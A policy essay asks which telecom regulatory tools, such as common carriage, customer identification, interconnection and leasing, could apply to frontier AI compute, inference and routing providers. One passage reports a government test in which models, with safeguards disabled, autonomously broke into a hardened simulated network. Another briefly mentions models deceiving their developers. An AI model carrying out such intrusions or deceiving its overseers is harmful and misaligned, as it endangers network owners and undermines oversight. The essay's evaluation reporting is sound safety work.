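# What telecom network regulation reveals about supervising frontier AI compute and inference providers

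## How telecom networks are regulated and how frontier AI is supplied

Telecommunications regulation governs the companies that carry calls, messages and data for the public. It began with the telegraph in the 1840s, and governments have since settled on a fairly stable set of tools: duties to connect networks and treat customers alike, subsidies for people the market would leave out, customer identity checks, legally authorised police access, failure reports, and licences.

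Artificial intelligence now also reaches its users through a chain of companies. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is too large to run on an ordinary computer, so most users send their requests over a network to a data centre, where a company runs the model for them. Some of these models can now do things that could cause large-scale harm. A government that wants to oversee them can draw on more than a century of telecom regulation, but it has to work out which rules would help and which companies in the chain they should apply to.

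### Who supplies what

The AI industry is usually described as four layers, with applications built on models, models on cloud computing, and cloud computing on chips. Ramzanali (2026) described these layers to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, and *Governing the AI transition* (2026), a Brookings commentary, uses the same four. Ramzanali calls this picture an oversimplification, and it omits two distinctions that matter for regulation. The company that owns a data center may not own the chips inside it, and the company that trained a model may not be the one running it. Separating these roles gives six layers.

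Chips are the bottom layer of the AI supply chain. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, its graphics processing units (GPUs). The next layer is data centres, the buildings that supply the chips with electricity, cooling and fibre-optic lines. Equinix, for example, leases data-centre space to companies that bring their own machines.

A compute provider rents out time on chips in a data centre, and the customer decides what to run on them. Lambda is one such provider, and its customers include the AI company Anthropic, as Parekh noted in *AI* (2026), a newsletter on Anthropic's draft share prospectus. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the fullest study of these companies as a point of regulation, defines them by how much freedom the customer has. Its definition includes services that offer flexible access to hardware and excludes those that offer a ready-made model.

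Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, train the models. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and the model answers a request by computing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

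An inference provider runs a trained model to answer customers' requests. The model may be its own, as when OpenAI serves GPT-6 Astra, or another developer's, as with Baseten. Zed's *Subprocessor List* names Baseten as the company whose infrastructure runs the feature that predicts a programmer's next edit in Zed, a code editor. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them, so an inference provider may have no contract with the model's developer. Applications are the products people use directly, such as Cursor, another code editor.

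Most of the large companies operate in more than one layer. Google designs its own AI chips, runs data centres, rents out computing power, trains the Gemini models, answers requests to them and builds them into Gmail. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers, and also its competitors, investors and customers, according to the company's prospectus as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic also rents Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX. It has built software that spreads its work across four families of chips at several suppliers, partly to avoid depending on any one of them. In autumn 2026 it began to sign leases for data centres that partners will build and manage for it alone. A rule for "compute providers" and a rule for "frontier developers" may therefore apply to the same company, or to two companies that own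 parts of each other.

### One request, from the editor to the chip and back

When a programmer asks Cursor why a piece of code keeps failing, the editor sends the question and some of the surrounding code to Cursor's own servers, which assemble the full text that the model will receive. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, this happens even when the programmer pays the model's developer directly and uses a personal access key. With a personal key in Zed, the editor sends the request straight to the provider without going through Zed's servers. The application company therefore usually sees everything sent to the model and knows whose account it came from, but a change of settings or editor can let requests bypass the company.

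Cursor's servers then send the request to a company that runs the model. Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and adds that requests to Cursor's own models may go to outside inference providers. The company running the model has to process the whole text of the request, but it may not know which programmer sent it. Its customer is Cursor, and unless Cursor passes on some identifier, requests from many thousands of programmers arrive under one account.

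Customers can also reach models through Amazon's Bedrock service, which runs many developers' models on Amazon's machines. The developer ordinarily sees none of the customers' requests or the models' answers, because the models run in accounts the developer cannot enter, as AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains. But AWS's *Data retention* lists certain models for which customers must agree that Amazon may keep their requests and answers and share them with the developer. For other models, customers can choose to have Amazon store nothing. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may still run automated checks for abuse and, in limited cases, may store or review the text.

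A provider that sees a request therefore does not necessarily keep it. Zed's *Privacy and Security* describes contracts under which model providers delete requests after answering them, except for models whose developers require records to be kept for safety reasons, such as those Anthropic calls "Covered Models". An inference provider under a deletion contract can stop a harmful request as it arrives but cannot search a month of past requests for a pattern.

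Companies further down the supply chain see much less detail. If the inference provider rents its machines, the compute provider knows who pays the bill and has basic technical data on how hard the hardware is working. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to measure how much computing a customer has used. To learn what data went into a training run, or whether the developer tested the model for a given ability, the compute provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues are arguing that such monitoring is feasible, not describing a working system, and they list customers disguising their workloads as an open problem. The compute provider can't distinguish a single question about broken code from the rest of a large inference workload. The owner of the building can measure electricity use and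 network traffic. Nvidia, which sold the chip, ordinarily learns nothing about how it is used.

The answer returns by the same route, and the same companies can read it, but they may not see what is done with it. Cursor can act as an agent, carrying out steps the model proposes, such as editing files and running commands. Those steps take place on the programmer's computer or on other systems that computer can reach. The inference provider learns of them only through the results in the next request.

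### Inference and dangerous capabilities

Several laws use compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which a duty applies, because training used to be the obvious indicator of what a model could do. Training still sets the limits, but a current model may work on a hard task for hours, writing out its reasoning, trying things, reading the results and trying again. How far it gets within those limits depends on how much inference someone pays for.

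In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of the chips rose 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing capacity therefore delivered nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as before. Even so, Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

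A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into well-defended networks or helping to make biological weapons. Developers set their own thresholds for rating these capabilities. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems. The rating also applies if the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", which is below Critical. Before Astra's release, it wrote that it could not rule out a Critical rating for that model.

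In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test that comes close to the second half of that definition. Its researchers had built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a company doing sensitive commercial research, without deliberately adding a way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as having three separately administered parts, for corporate, management and research systems, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. Its only instruction was to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research part.

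According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. A model had first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, all of it for inference. Nobody retrained the model for the task, and AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could each have improved the results.

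During the test, no human or AI defenders were watching the network, one standard Windows protection was off, and a router configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is therefore good evidence that these models can find their own way through a hardened network, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform against active defenders. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, which are normally on when the public uses them. How much a customer can use a model for hacking therefore depends on both the model's capability and the safeguards that the company running it keeps in place.

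### Telecom regulation, from monopoly to competition

Congress paid for the first telegraph line in the United States, Samuel Morse's demonstration line of 1844, and the Post Office later ran it, as Ramzanali recounts. Private companies built most of the telegraph lines that followed and, after 1876, most of the telephone network. By the 1930s one of them, AT&T, owned most of the country's local telephone companies, the main long-distance network and the factories that made the telephones. The Communications Act of 1934 left this monopoly intact and created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to supervise it, along with telegraph and radio. The FCC and the state commissions controlled prices and service, while AT&T kept its territory.

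Competition began at the edges of AT&T's network. In its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, the FCC ruled that AT&T could not stop customers from attaching other companies' equipment, which opened the way for the answering machine, the fax machine and the modem. Under a 1982 antitrust settlement, AT&T gave up its local companies in 1984. By the 1990s telephone calls, television and data could all travel as the same digital signals, so separate rules for each industry made less sense. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let telephone and cable companies into each other's markets and required the FCC to find and open the points where an established company could block a newcomer. Brookings counts more than 100 rulemakings and other actions in the period that followed, and describes the FCC's shift from managing monopolies to refereeing between competitors. It judges the outcome as mixed, because the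 industry consolidated again and the old AT&T re-formed in key respects.

In most European countries, by contrast, the state ran the telephone service, often as part of the post office. Britain privatised British Telecom in 1984. European Commission directives opened the other national markets in steps, from equipment in 1988 to full competition in voice telephony in most member states at the start of 1998. Each country now has its own regulator, such as Ofcom in Britain or the Bundesnetzagentur in Germany. The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865 and now a United Nations agency, coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards between countries.

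These bodies' tools serve different purposes, and most remained in use after the monopolies ended. Interconnection rules link separate networks so that their customers can reach each other, and common carriage obliges a company to carry anyone's traffic on fair terms. Universal service makes a basic connection available and affordable to everyone, usually through a levy on providers. Customer identification rules, also called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, tie a number or an account to a real person who can be traced if it is misused. Lawful interception rules require providers to build functions into their networks that give authorities access to particular communications when the law permits it. Incident reporting tells the regulator about outages and breaches that a company might not otherwise disclose. Spectrum licences keep radio users from interfering with each other, and permission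 to operate lets a government decide who may run a network.

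## When a telecom rule can be carried over to AI

Anyone who proposes regulating AI companies with a telecom rule is arguing by analogy from two premises. The first is that the rule worked in telecom because certain conditions held there, and the second is that the same conditions hold for AI providers. If both are true, the rule should work for AI too. A good record in telecom supports only part of the first premise, because it shows that the rule worked but not which conditions made it work.

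Lawmakers can get those facts wrong even inside telecom. In *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy*, Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025) describe the fight over the leasing rules in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which both saw from inside the FCC. A newcomer could not afford to lay lines to every suburban house, so Congress let newcomers lease parts of the established companies' networks at low regulated rates. This made sense only if newcomers had no other way to compete, but the rivals that finally took the customers were mobile and cable companies with their own networks. The leasing rules let companies profit by reselling capacity without building anything, and lawyers argued over them for a decade.

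Mandatory interconnection worked much better. Nuechterlein and Shelanski explain that a telephone becomes more useful with every person it can reach, and almost nobody in the early 1900s wanted two telephones on separate networks. Without the rule, customers would all have ended up with the biggest company. In 2001, the FCC imposed a similar rule on AOL's instant messaging as a condition of AOL's merger with Time Warner. It dropped the rule two years later after finding that many people were willing to use several messaging services at once, so the reason for requiring telephone companies to interconnect did not apply.

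### How far the comparison goes

Nuechterlein and Shelanski wrote mainly about search engines, app stores and social networks. They think regulators can learn from telecom history which questions to ask, and that the answers will differ from market to market. *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, a 2024 essay by Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, compares telephony with AI models directly. Lawrence calls the analogy "highly imperfect" but useful, because regulators have decades of experience with telephones.

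The main similarity in the essay is economic. A telephone company and a frontier developer both spend enormous sums before serving anyone, then relatively little on each additional customer. This similarity has weakened since 2024 because a model working on a hard task can occupy expensive chips for hours, while one more telephone call still costs a network almost nothing.

Lawrence also lists differences. Telephone networks only carry what people say to each other, while a model produces the content. OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years, whereas telephone networks get a new generation once or twice a decade. Both people on a telephone call gain from it, while the people whose writing trained a model may gain nothing from its answers.

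Lawrence's most useful observation for the oversight of dangerous models is that police can get records from every carrier in the American telephone market, even though it has several large carriers, smaller ones and countless points of access. This suggests that a market with many AI companies would not necessarily be too scattered to secure, as some people worry. Lawrence credits decades of legislation and heavy spending on staff and systems by both carriers and agencies. But telephone companies mostly hand over information about customers, while Lawrence expects that AI companies would have to detect and block malicious users. That is harder, so experience with telephone records is weaker evidence that companies can do it.

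A Brookings commentary uses the 1996 Act differently, as a case study in what happens when a new technology creates bottlenecks. It recommends regulating the behaviour of whoever controls the bottlenecks instead of defining the technology. Under its proposal, AI companies would first have to offer computing power and models to others on fair terms, with exceptions for safety and national security. Safety testing, audits and other oversight would follow, on the ground that nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test.

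That ordering is hard to defend for dangerous capabilities. A government inspector needs access to a model, but a law can grant that access without also granting it to the developer's competitors and customers. Wide access to a model that can break into hardened networks adds to the danger. Most of the difficult cases would then depend on the safety exception, which the commentary does not develop.

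Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the most ambitious use of the analogy in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They would treat cloud computing as a utility that sells computing capacity "like electricity" and bar cloud companies from also owning models and applications. Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. Where regulators don't separate these businesses, they could require chip makers, cloud companies and model developers to serve all customers on equal terms. Narechania and Sitaraman think the structure of the AI industry is stable enough to regulate now, even though the models keep changing.

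Narechania and Sitaraman expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust cases brought afterwards. Nuechterlein and Shelanski draw nearly the opposite advice from a similar history. Because the leasing rules cost so much, they would require proof that each new mandate is worthwhile. This disagreement is about market power, which is also the main subject of the Brookings piece and of most of Lawrence's essay. Even in a fair market, a provider could sell computing power to someone planning an attack, so whether a telecom rule would help with dangerous capabilities depends on different facts.

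### The four conditions

Much of telecom oversight works through a middleman. The state wants to prevent or investigate something that a customer does, and it gives orders to the company that serves the customer. The company has to be within the state's power, it has to notice when the order applies, the order needs some workable trigger, and the customer has to be the source of the trouble. Stated as conditions:

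1. The activity passes through a provider the state can reach.
2. The provider can observe what the rule turns on.
3. A measurable quantity tracks the harm.
4. The harm comes from customers' use and not from the provider's own product.

American mobile networks meet the condition about reach. The three largest together receive thousands of police requests a day, as Lawrence notes, and have service centres solely to answer them. Most telephone companies also operate within one country, which makes them easier to reach than the large AI companies, which do not. But a rule can lose its reach over time. Nearly every American household had a landline in 1996 and about a quarter have one now, by Nuechterlein and Shelanski's figures, so rules written for landlines cover a shrinking share of calls. AI users can also avoid regulated providers, for example by running an open-weight model on private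 machines.

Telephone companies could easily observe what a rule covered as long as it concerned who called whom. They keep call logs and the locations of the mobile masts that handled each call, because they need this data to run the network and send bills. But they cannot read a message that the sender's phone has encrypted so that only the recipient's phone can open it, so they lack the information to comply with a rule that depends on the message's content. In AI, whether a provider can observe what a rule covers depends heavily on the layer, since an inference provider sees far more than a compute provider does.

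The rules for attaching equipment to the telephone network are a good example of regulation based on measurement. *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman 1999), an FCC staff paper, describes how the agency replaced AT&T's ban on other companies' devices with technical limits, first adopted in 1975. The limits were meant to prevent damage to the network, and an engineer could test a modem against them before anyone plugged it in. The leasing rules had no comparable test. The FCC had to decide which parts of a network newcomers really needed, and courts repeatedly found that it had required too much sharing without justifying the cost. For AI, legislators have mostly relied on the amount of computing used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider this an increasingly poor proxy for danger.

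The harm can come from a carrier's customers or from the carrier itself. During Prohibition, bootleggers ran their business by telephone, and the police tapped their lines. The telephone company supplied nothing illegal, so it made sense to go after the callers. But when telephone companies began to sell data processing, the FCC feared that they would give rival data firms worse service, or use money from their regulated telephone business to undercut them. Rules about customers would not have prevented this, so the FCC regulated the carriers' own conduct.

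A rule does not always need all four conditions. An outage report, for example, concerns the provider's own network and makes sense even if no customer has done anything wrong. The condition about customers' use matters most for rules that try to control harm by identifying, watching or cutting off particular customers.

### The carrier and the content

Telecom law has long separated companies that carry messages from companies that choose what to say. The National Academies' *Broadband* (2002) explains the term "common carrier" partly by contrast with a television station owner, who picks the programmes. US law defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, explains how this applies to a telephone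 call. A speaker creates the sound, the telephone company transmits it, and the other person replies in the same way.

If someone telephones a friend to ask how to break into a company's network, any expertise in the answer comes from the friend. The telephone company can cut the line, but it can't change what the friend knows or how careful they are. If the same person asks a model, the inference provider's machines compute the answer from parameters the developer set in training. The developer can train the model to refuse, and the company running it can filter out certain requests, limit the model's tools, or withdraw the model. A model also differs from a television station because it composes a new answer to each request instead of sending everyone the same preselected programme.

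A provider can also make its existing customers more dangerous by upgrading its product. GPT-6 Astra solved the UK AI Security Institute's test network and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. A company that replaced Sol with Astra and left the safeguards off would greatly increase what its customers could do, which does not happen when a telephone company upgrades its exchange. Even an accurate register of customers would not show this change.

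Some of the risk does not involve customers. The frontier AI risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan list include models deceiving their own developers, possibly while still in training, and insiders sabotaging systems inside the company. Rules aimed at customers would come too late for the deception and would not cover the sabotage.

Who the customer is still matters. A thief and a network's owner can both ask a model to find flaws in the network, and the model can give them much the same answer. The customer chooses the target and decides what to do with the result, so checking the customer's identity can help a provider decide which requests to allow. For AI, the condition that harm comes from customers' use is often only partly true. In those cases, rules about customers can supplement rules about the model and its safeguards but can't replace them.

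The models that solved the institute's test network had to work out a way in that neither the customer nor any author whose work they learned from had beforehand. This distinguishes them from telephones, though one passage in the Sixth Circuit's opinion might seem to narrow the gap. The court remarked that computers do not generate ideas or thoughts as such, and that an information service "generates" information by putting knowledge into a tangible form. On that view, a model resembles a library, and the knowledge belongs to the people who wrote the books. But the court was interpreting a word in a 1996 statute, not describing modern models.

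### The Computer Inquiries

In the 1960s, the FCC first had to distinguish carrying information from processing it. Businesses had begun to use computers remotely, sending data over telephone lines and getting results back, much as people now use an inference provider. In 1966 the FCC opened the first of three proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries. According to Oxman, it tried to settle whether companies that processed data should be common carriers and whether carriers that also processed data needed special rules.

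In its 1971 decision, the FCC left data-processing companies unregulated because it had found plenty of competition among them and no natural barrier to new ones. Telephone companies could enter the business only through a separate affiliate, and had to serve that affiliate's competitors equally well. Both policies were meant to keep the market open. The FCC did not consider whether a remote computer could do something dangerous, and it had little reason to then.

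The line was hard to draw. Cannon (2003) recounts in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* that in the first inquiry, the FCC divided computers into those that ran the network and those that people used over a telephone line. In the second, decided in 1980, it classified services instead. A "basic" service offered only the capacity to move information. An "enhanced" service used computer processing to act on the content, format or code of what the customer sent, gave the customer different or additional information, or let the customer interact with stored information.

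Oxman compares a basic service to an oil pipeline and an enhanced service to a refinery. The pipeline delivers the same oil that went in, while the refinery turns it into petrol. Customers may need both, and one company may own both, but only the pipeline was subject to common-carrier rules. By this test an inference provider offers an enhanced service, because the customer sends in a question and gets back something different.

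In the third inquiry the FCC kept the two categories but let telephone companies offer enhanced services without a separate affiliate, relying on accounting rules and other safeguards. A federal appeals court sent that decision back for a better explanation. In 1996 Congress put the two categories into the Telecommunications Act, renaming basic service "telecommunications service" and enhanced service "information service." The Act's definition of an information service lists eight things a company might let customers do with information, beginning with "generating" it.

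### When the category decides the rule

Internet access soon proved hard to classify under these definitions. A broadband company carries data to and from other people's websites, like a telephone company, but it also gives customers a way to retrieve stored information. The classification mattered because common-carrier duties apply together, including fair rates, interconnection and contributions to universal service.

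For almost twenty years the FCC treated internet access as an information service. In 2010 it tried to stop broadband companies from blocking or slowing websites without classifying the companies as common carriers, but a court held that it could impose such rules only on common carriers. To impose the rules, the FCC had to reclassify the companies, which it did in 2015 under President Obama. It reversed that decision in 2017 under President Trump and restored it in 2024 under President Biden. Common-carrier status brought so many unwanted duties that the FCC waived most of them in the 2024 order.

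Broadband over the same cable was thus classified as an information service in 2014, a telecommunications service in 2016 and an information service again in 2019. Courts upheld both the 2015 order and its repeal because, under a doctrine known as *Chevron*, they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in June 2024, so the Sixth Circuit read the statute for itself when it set aside the latest order on 2 January 2025. It reasoned that a company provides an information service if it offers customers the capability to retrieve information, as any broadband company does. For mobile internet, which has a separate definition, part of the argument depended on the word "the" in "the public switched network". State net neutrality laws stayed in effect, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reported, so what a broadband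 company may do still depends partly on where its customers live.

The ruling also left AI in the unregulated category. The court accepted the FCC's description of services that process information, which included cloud computing and machine learning. This became a problem for the FCC later in 2025, when it had begun to ask whether it could override state AI laws. Its chair, Brendan Carr, pointed to Section 253 of the Communications Act, under which states may not prohibit anyone from providing a telecommunications service. Arizona, California, 20 other states and the District of Columbia argued in *Reply Comments of the States* (2025) that Section 253 does not apply to AI because AI is "a classic information service".

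Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* goes further, suggesting that an AI service delivered over broadband may be neither an information service nor a telecommunications service. An information service by definition reaches its customers "via telecommunications", and broadband no longer counts as telecommunications after the Sixth Circuit's decision. The paper also notes that the FCC gave up much of the authority it later wanted when it repealed the 2015 order.

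The argument matters for safety oversight as well as for the power of the states. In an executive order, President Trump directed the FCC chair to begin a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. FedScoop reported that Carr promised to open one. Such a standard could give the government a good deal of information about dangerous capabilities. But if the FCC adopted it under the existing Act, a court could strike it down without considering whether the reports were useful, because the case would depend on definitions that go back to 1980.

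Ball and Ramakrishnan propose one way to avoid relying on technical categories, which is to apply frontier AI rules to companies above a certain size, measured for example by yearly spending on AI research or computing power, and regulate each company's activities as a whole. Legislators would not need to write a new definition each time training methods changed. The approach would also suit the largest developers, whose own products are a main source of risk. It fits inference providers less well, since a company can run other people's powerful models for thousands of customers while doing little research of its own. For these providers, the law still has to specify which activities create a duty.

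### Four hard cases

In practice, a company that rents out bare chips has more in common with a telephone company than with an information service, although US law classes it as the latter because it processes data. The customer brings the model and decides what to ask it, and the compute provider supplies working machines. If the customer trains or runs something dangerous, the harm comes from the customer's use. A duty to identify customers would therefore be aimed at the right party. The difficulty would be that the provider can see so little of what happens on the chips. The legal classification doesn't show whom a duty should target or how much the provider can observe.

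Hosting a customer's open-weight model is a less clear case because the phrase covers two kinds of business. In one, the customer uploads a model, perhaps after altering it, and pays for machines that run only that model. The host didn't choose the model and may have no right to inspect it, so it resembles a company renting out chips. In the other, the host picks popular open-weight models and sells their outputs. It didn't train those models, but it chose to sell them and can filter requests or drop a model that proves dangerous, so it bears some responsibility for the product.

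Even this second host has limited control. Narechania and Sitaraman distinguish services that return only a model's answers from "model hubs", where developers can often download the model itself. If a hub also offers the same model, a customer the host turns away can download a copy and run it elsewhere without the host's filters.

The comparison with a carrier is weakest when a company serves its own model, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra. The company trained the model, decides when to release it, sets its safeguards, and can change all of these. Customer checks still help against deliberate misuse, but a government would also need rules about testing the model and keeping its safeguards in place, which have no real equivalent in common-carrier law.

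Routing looks most like telecommunications. A router here is a company that forwards customers' requests to models run by others. If the customer names the model and the router passes the question and answer along unaltered, the service fits the statutory definition of telecommunications almost word for word. But many customers prefer to let the router pick a model based on price or difficulty, in which case the customer no longer specifies where the request goes. If the router also adds instructions or background material, as Cursor's servers do when they assemble the text for a model, it changes the content too.

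A router could switch from one arrangement to the other in a software update. It could also bundle routing with its own models, and bundling has affected how telecom law classifies a service. In 1998, when customers usually bought internet access from a different company, the FCC classed high-speed data transmission over telephone lines as a telecommunications service. Four years later, when cable companies sold the line and the access together, it classed the whole package as an information service. A duty that applied to "routers" would encourage the same kind of redesign. A duty on whichever company chose the model would be harder to escape, because a router that started choosing for its customers would take on the duty.

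## Interconnection and the duty to serve customers alike

American telecom law contains four separate duties that people often lump together as common carriage, and some worked much better than others. Suppose a bakery wants a telephone line in a town with one established telephone company. Under the duty to serve, the company has to connect the bakery. The ban on unreasonable discrimination stops it from charging the bakery twice what it charges the café next door for the same service. The interconnection duty applies when a rival has its own wires, and requires the company to let the rival's customers call the bakery. Under the leasing duty, a rival without wires can rent the company's line into the bakery and sell telephone service over it.

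A company can obey one of these rules while breaking another, for example by charging all its customers the same price but refusing to connect its network to anyone else's. The rules differ even more when applied to AI. Requiring a frontier developer to answer every software company's requests at the same price is a modest demand compared with requiring it to give its competitors a copy of the model.

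### The four duties in American law

The duty to treat customers equally is much older than the telephone. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, trace it to English courts, which have applied a similar duty to inns since at least the fourteenth century. The 1846 bylaws of Samuel Morse's telegraph company said that "the first to come shall be first served". According to Ramzanali, one motive was to stop speculators from profiting by getting news early. Government messages, however, could go first in "great public emergencies".

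Section 201 of the Communications Act of 1934 requires a carrier to provide service "upon reasonable request", at charges and on terms that are "just and reasonable" (U.S. Code, 2011). Whether a customer made such a request can matter in a dispute. The FCC (1996) considered a complaint from ATC, a company whose carrier had refused to provide Mailgram, a Western Union message service. The agency would not dismiss the claim, but it asked which specific requests ATC had made under the carrier's tariff (its published schedule of services and prices).

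Section 202 bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between customers who buy "like" services. It still allows many differences, such as lower rates at night or separate rates for the press and the government. Courts ask whether two services are alike, then whether the carrier treats their buyers differently, and then whether it has a good reason for the difference.

The Act also requires carriers to publish their prices and practices in advance. The FCC can suspend a new price or practice for up to five months while it investigates, and the carrier must show that a new charge is reasonable. A customer harmed by a violation can complain to the FCC or sue for damages and legal fees.

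Even before 1996, the FCC could, after a hearing, order two carriers to connect their networks. Interconnection was essential for MCI, which began selling long-distance calls between large cities in the 1970s. Nuechterlein and Shelanski point out that MCI would have had little business if its customers could have called only each other. The 1996 Act made the duty general, and Section 251, in the U.S. Code (2015), requires every carrier to connect with others, directly or indirectly. Established local companies must connect at any technically feasible point, with quality at least equal to what they provide themselves.

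A large company can still put a small one out of business by negotiating slowly, so the U.S. Code's *Procedures for negotiation, arbitration, and approval of agreements* (2015), better known as Section 252, sets deadlines. If the two companies have not agreed after 135 days, either can ask the state's utility commission to arbitrate, and the commission must decide within nine months of the original request to negotiate. Other carriers can then demand the same terms.

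Only the established local companies must lease out "network elements," such as lines and switches, separately. Congress told the FCC to consider whether a newcomer's access to proprietary elements was "necessary" and whether lacking an element would "impair" the newcomer's ability to compete.

The 1996 Act also let customers keep their telephone numbers when they changed companies, a rule that did not require any carrier to share equipment with a competitor. Nuechterlein and Shelanski consider this a clear success, because it cost the carriers relatively little and put all of them under pressure to keep their customers happy.

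### Cost-based prices and the argument over investment

A duty to lease means little unless someone sets the price, because an unwilling owner can ask too much. Congress said the price should reflect cost. The FCC chose a method called total element long-run incremental cost, or TELRIC, which is based on what the element would cost now rather than what the company originally paid. The calculation assumes the most efficient technology available and the cheapest layout that still uses the company's existing exchange buildings, then adds a share of general overheads.

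Suppose the equipment for one line originally cost $300, its modern equivalent costs $200, and the yearly cost of capital and depreciation is 20 percent of the equipment's price. The company would need $60 a year to cover that cost based on the original price, but would get $40 under the FCC's method. The allowance for maintenance and overheads would be the same in both cases.

The established companies argued that nobody would build a network if they could rent one at the price of ideal equipment. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Because the calculation kept the old exchange buildings, prices were never as low as in a perfectly efficient network, and state commissions took time to lower them when technology improved. The commissions could also adjust prices for faster depreciation and riskier capital. Most importantly, the newcomers said they had invested $55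 billion in new facilities from 1996 through 2000, and the established companies did not dispute the figure.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The Court only had to decide whether the FCC's method was unreasonable, so it did not need to know how much the newcomers would have invested without leasing. The newcomers also invested during a boom. Ramzanali blames overinvestment in telecom infrastructure, along with financial engineering and fraud, for the bubble that burst soon afterwards.

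Nuechterlein and Shelanski think leasing discouraged both incumbents and their rivals from building networks. They cite Justice Breyer's argument in an earlier case that meaningful competition arises in the parts of a business that rivals do not share. But the later success of cable and mobile companies doesn't show how much construction the leasing rules prevented.

The FCC was inconsistent about this. *"Open Access" to Monopoly Cable Platforms* (Katkin, 2001) compares two of its access disputes. In 1999 the agency gave rival companies direct access to the INTELSAT satellite system at wholesale rates, partly because it expected this to encourage companies to build more communications facilities. When internet providers asked for similar access to cable lines, opponents replied that sharing would discourage the cable companies from building, and in 2002 the FCC was still considering the question.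 Meanwhile, telephone companies had to open their high-speed lines to other internet providers, although customers could use either kind of line for the same purpose.

The same pricing method would be awkward for AI chips. A cloud company that bought thousands of chips last year would have to rent them out at a price based on this year's better ones. Regulators could allow for rapid depreciation, but they would have to guess how quickly the next generation of chips would arrive. If they guessed badly, a compute provider could lose money on every chip it was forced to rent out.

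### *Carterfone* and the break-up of the Bell System

The 1968 *Carterfone* decision concerned a device that connected a two-way radio to an ordinary telephone. AT&T said its ban on the device protected the network. Applying Sections 201 and 202, the FCC found that the device did no harm and that the ban was unreasonable and discriminatory. The decision still allowed AT&T to propose standards against harmful devices. AT&T responded by requiring customers to put a protective unit, which it supplied, between their own equipment and the line, until the FCC adopted its own technical limits.

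Lawrence reports that the number of firms in the telephone equipment industry nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. Much of this growth therefore came while AT&T still controlled the terms of connection. A standard plug, the telephone jack, later let manufacturers design equipment without dealing with AT&T.

AT&T still had a strong reason to favour its own factories. Before the break-up it controlled over 85 percent of local service and, through its subsidiary Western Electric, 82 percent of the equipment market. In 1982 the local Bell companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric. By 1986, when AT&T no longer owned them, that share had fallen to 58 percent. Equipment was changing quickly in those years, so the separation may not explain the whole fall. But these were largely the same buyers with the same networks, and Western Electric is unlikely to have been the best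 choice for 92 percent of their equipment.

The patent research Lawrence cites found that the rate and variety of invention in the industry rose after AT&T's break-up. It also found that Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research centre, produced no fewer high-quality patents, although many people had feared the break-up would ruin it. Regulators had less to police after the break-up because it removed much of the motive for the kind of discrimination that *Carterfone* had prohibited.

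### Ramzanali's proposal and the Windsurf case

Interconnection is the least useful of the four duties for AI, because a programmer who uses Claude does not need to reach people who use GPT-6 Astra. The closest equivalent would be a standard way for applications to connect to models, which Lawrence suggests by analogy with the telephone jack. This could modestly improve safety, because hospitals and other customers could switch models more easily if a government ordered a company to withdraw a dangerous one.

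Leasing would be much riskier if the leased element were the model itself. A telephone company can take back a leased line when the contract ends, but a developer that gives a rival its model's parameters can't be sure of getting back every copy. The rival could also remove the model's safeguards or lose the parameters to a thief.

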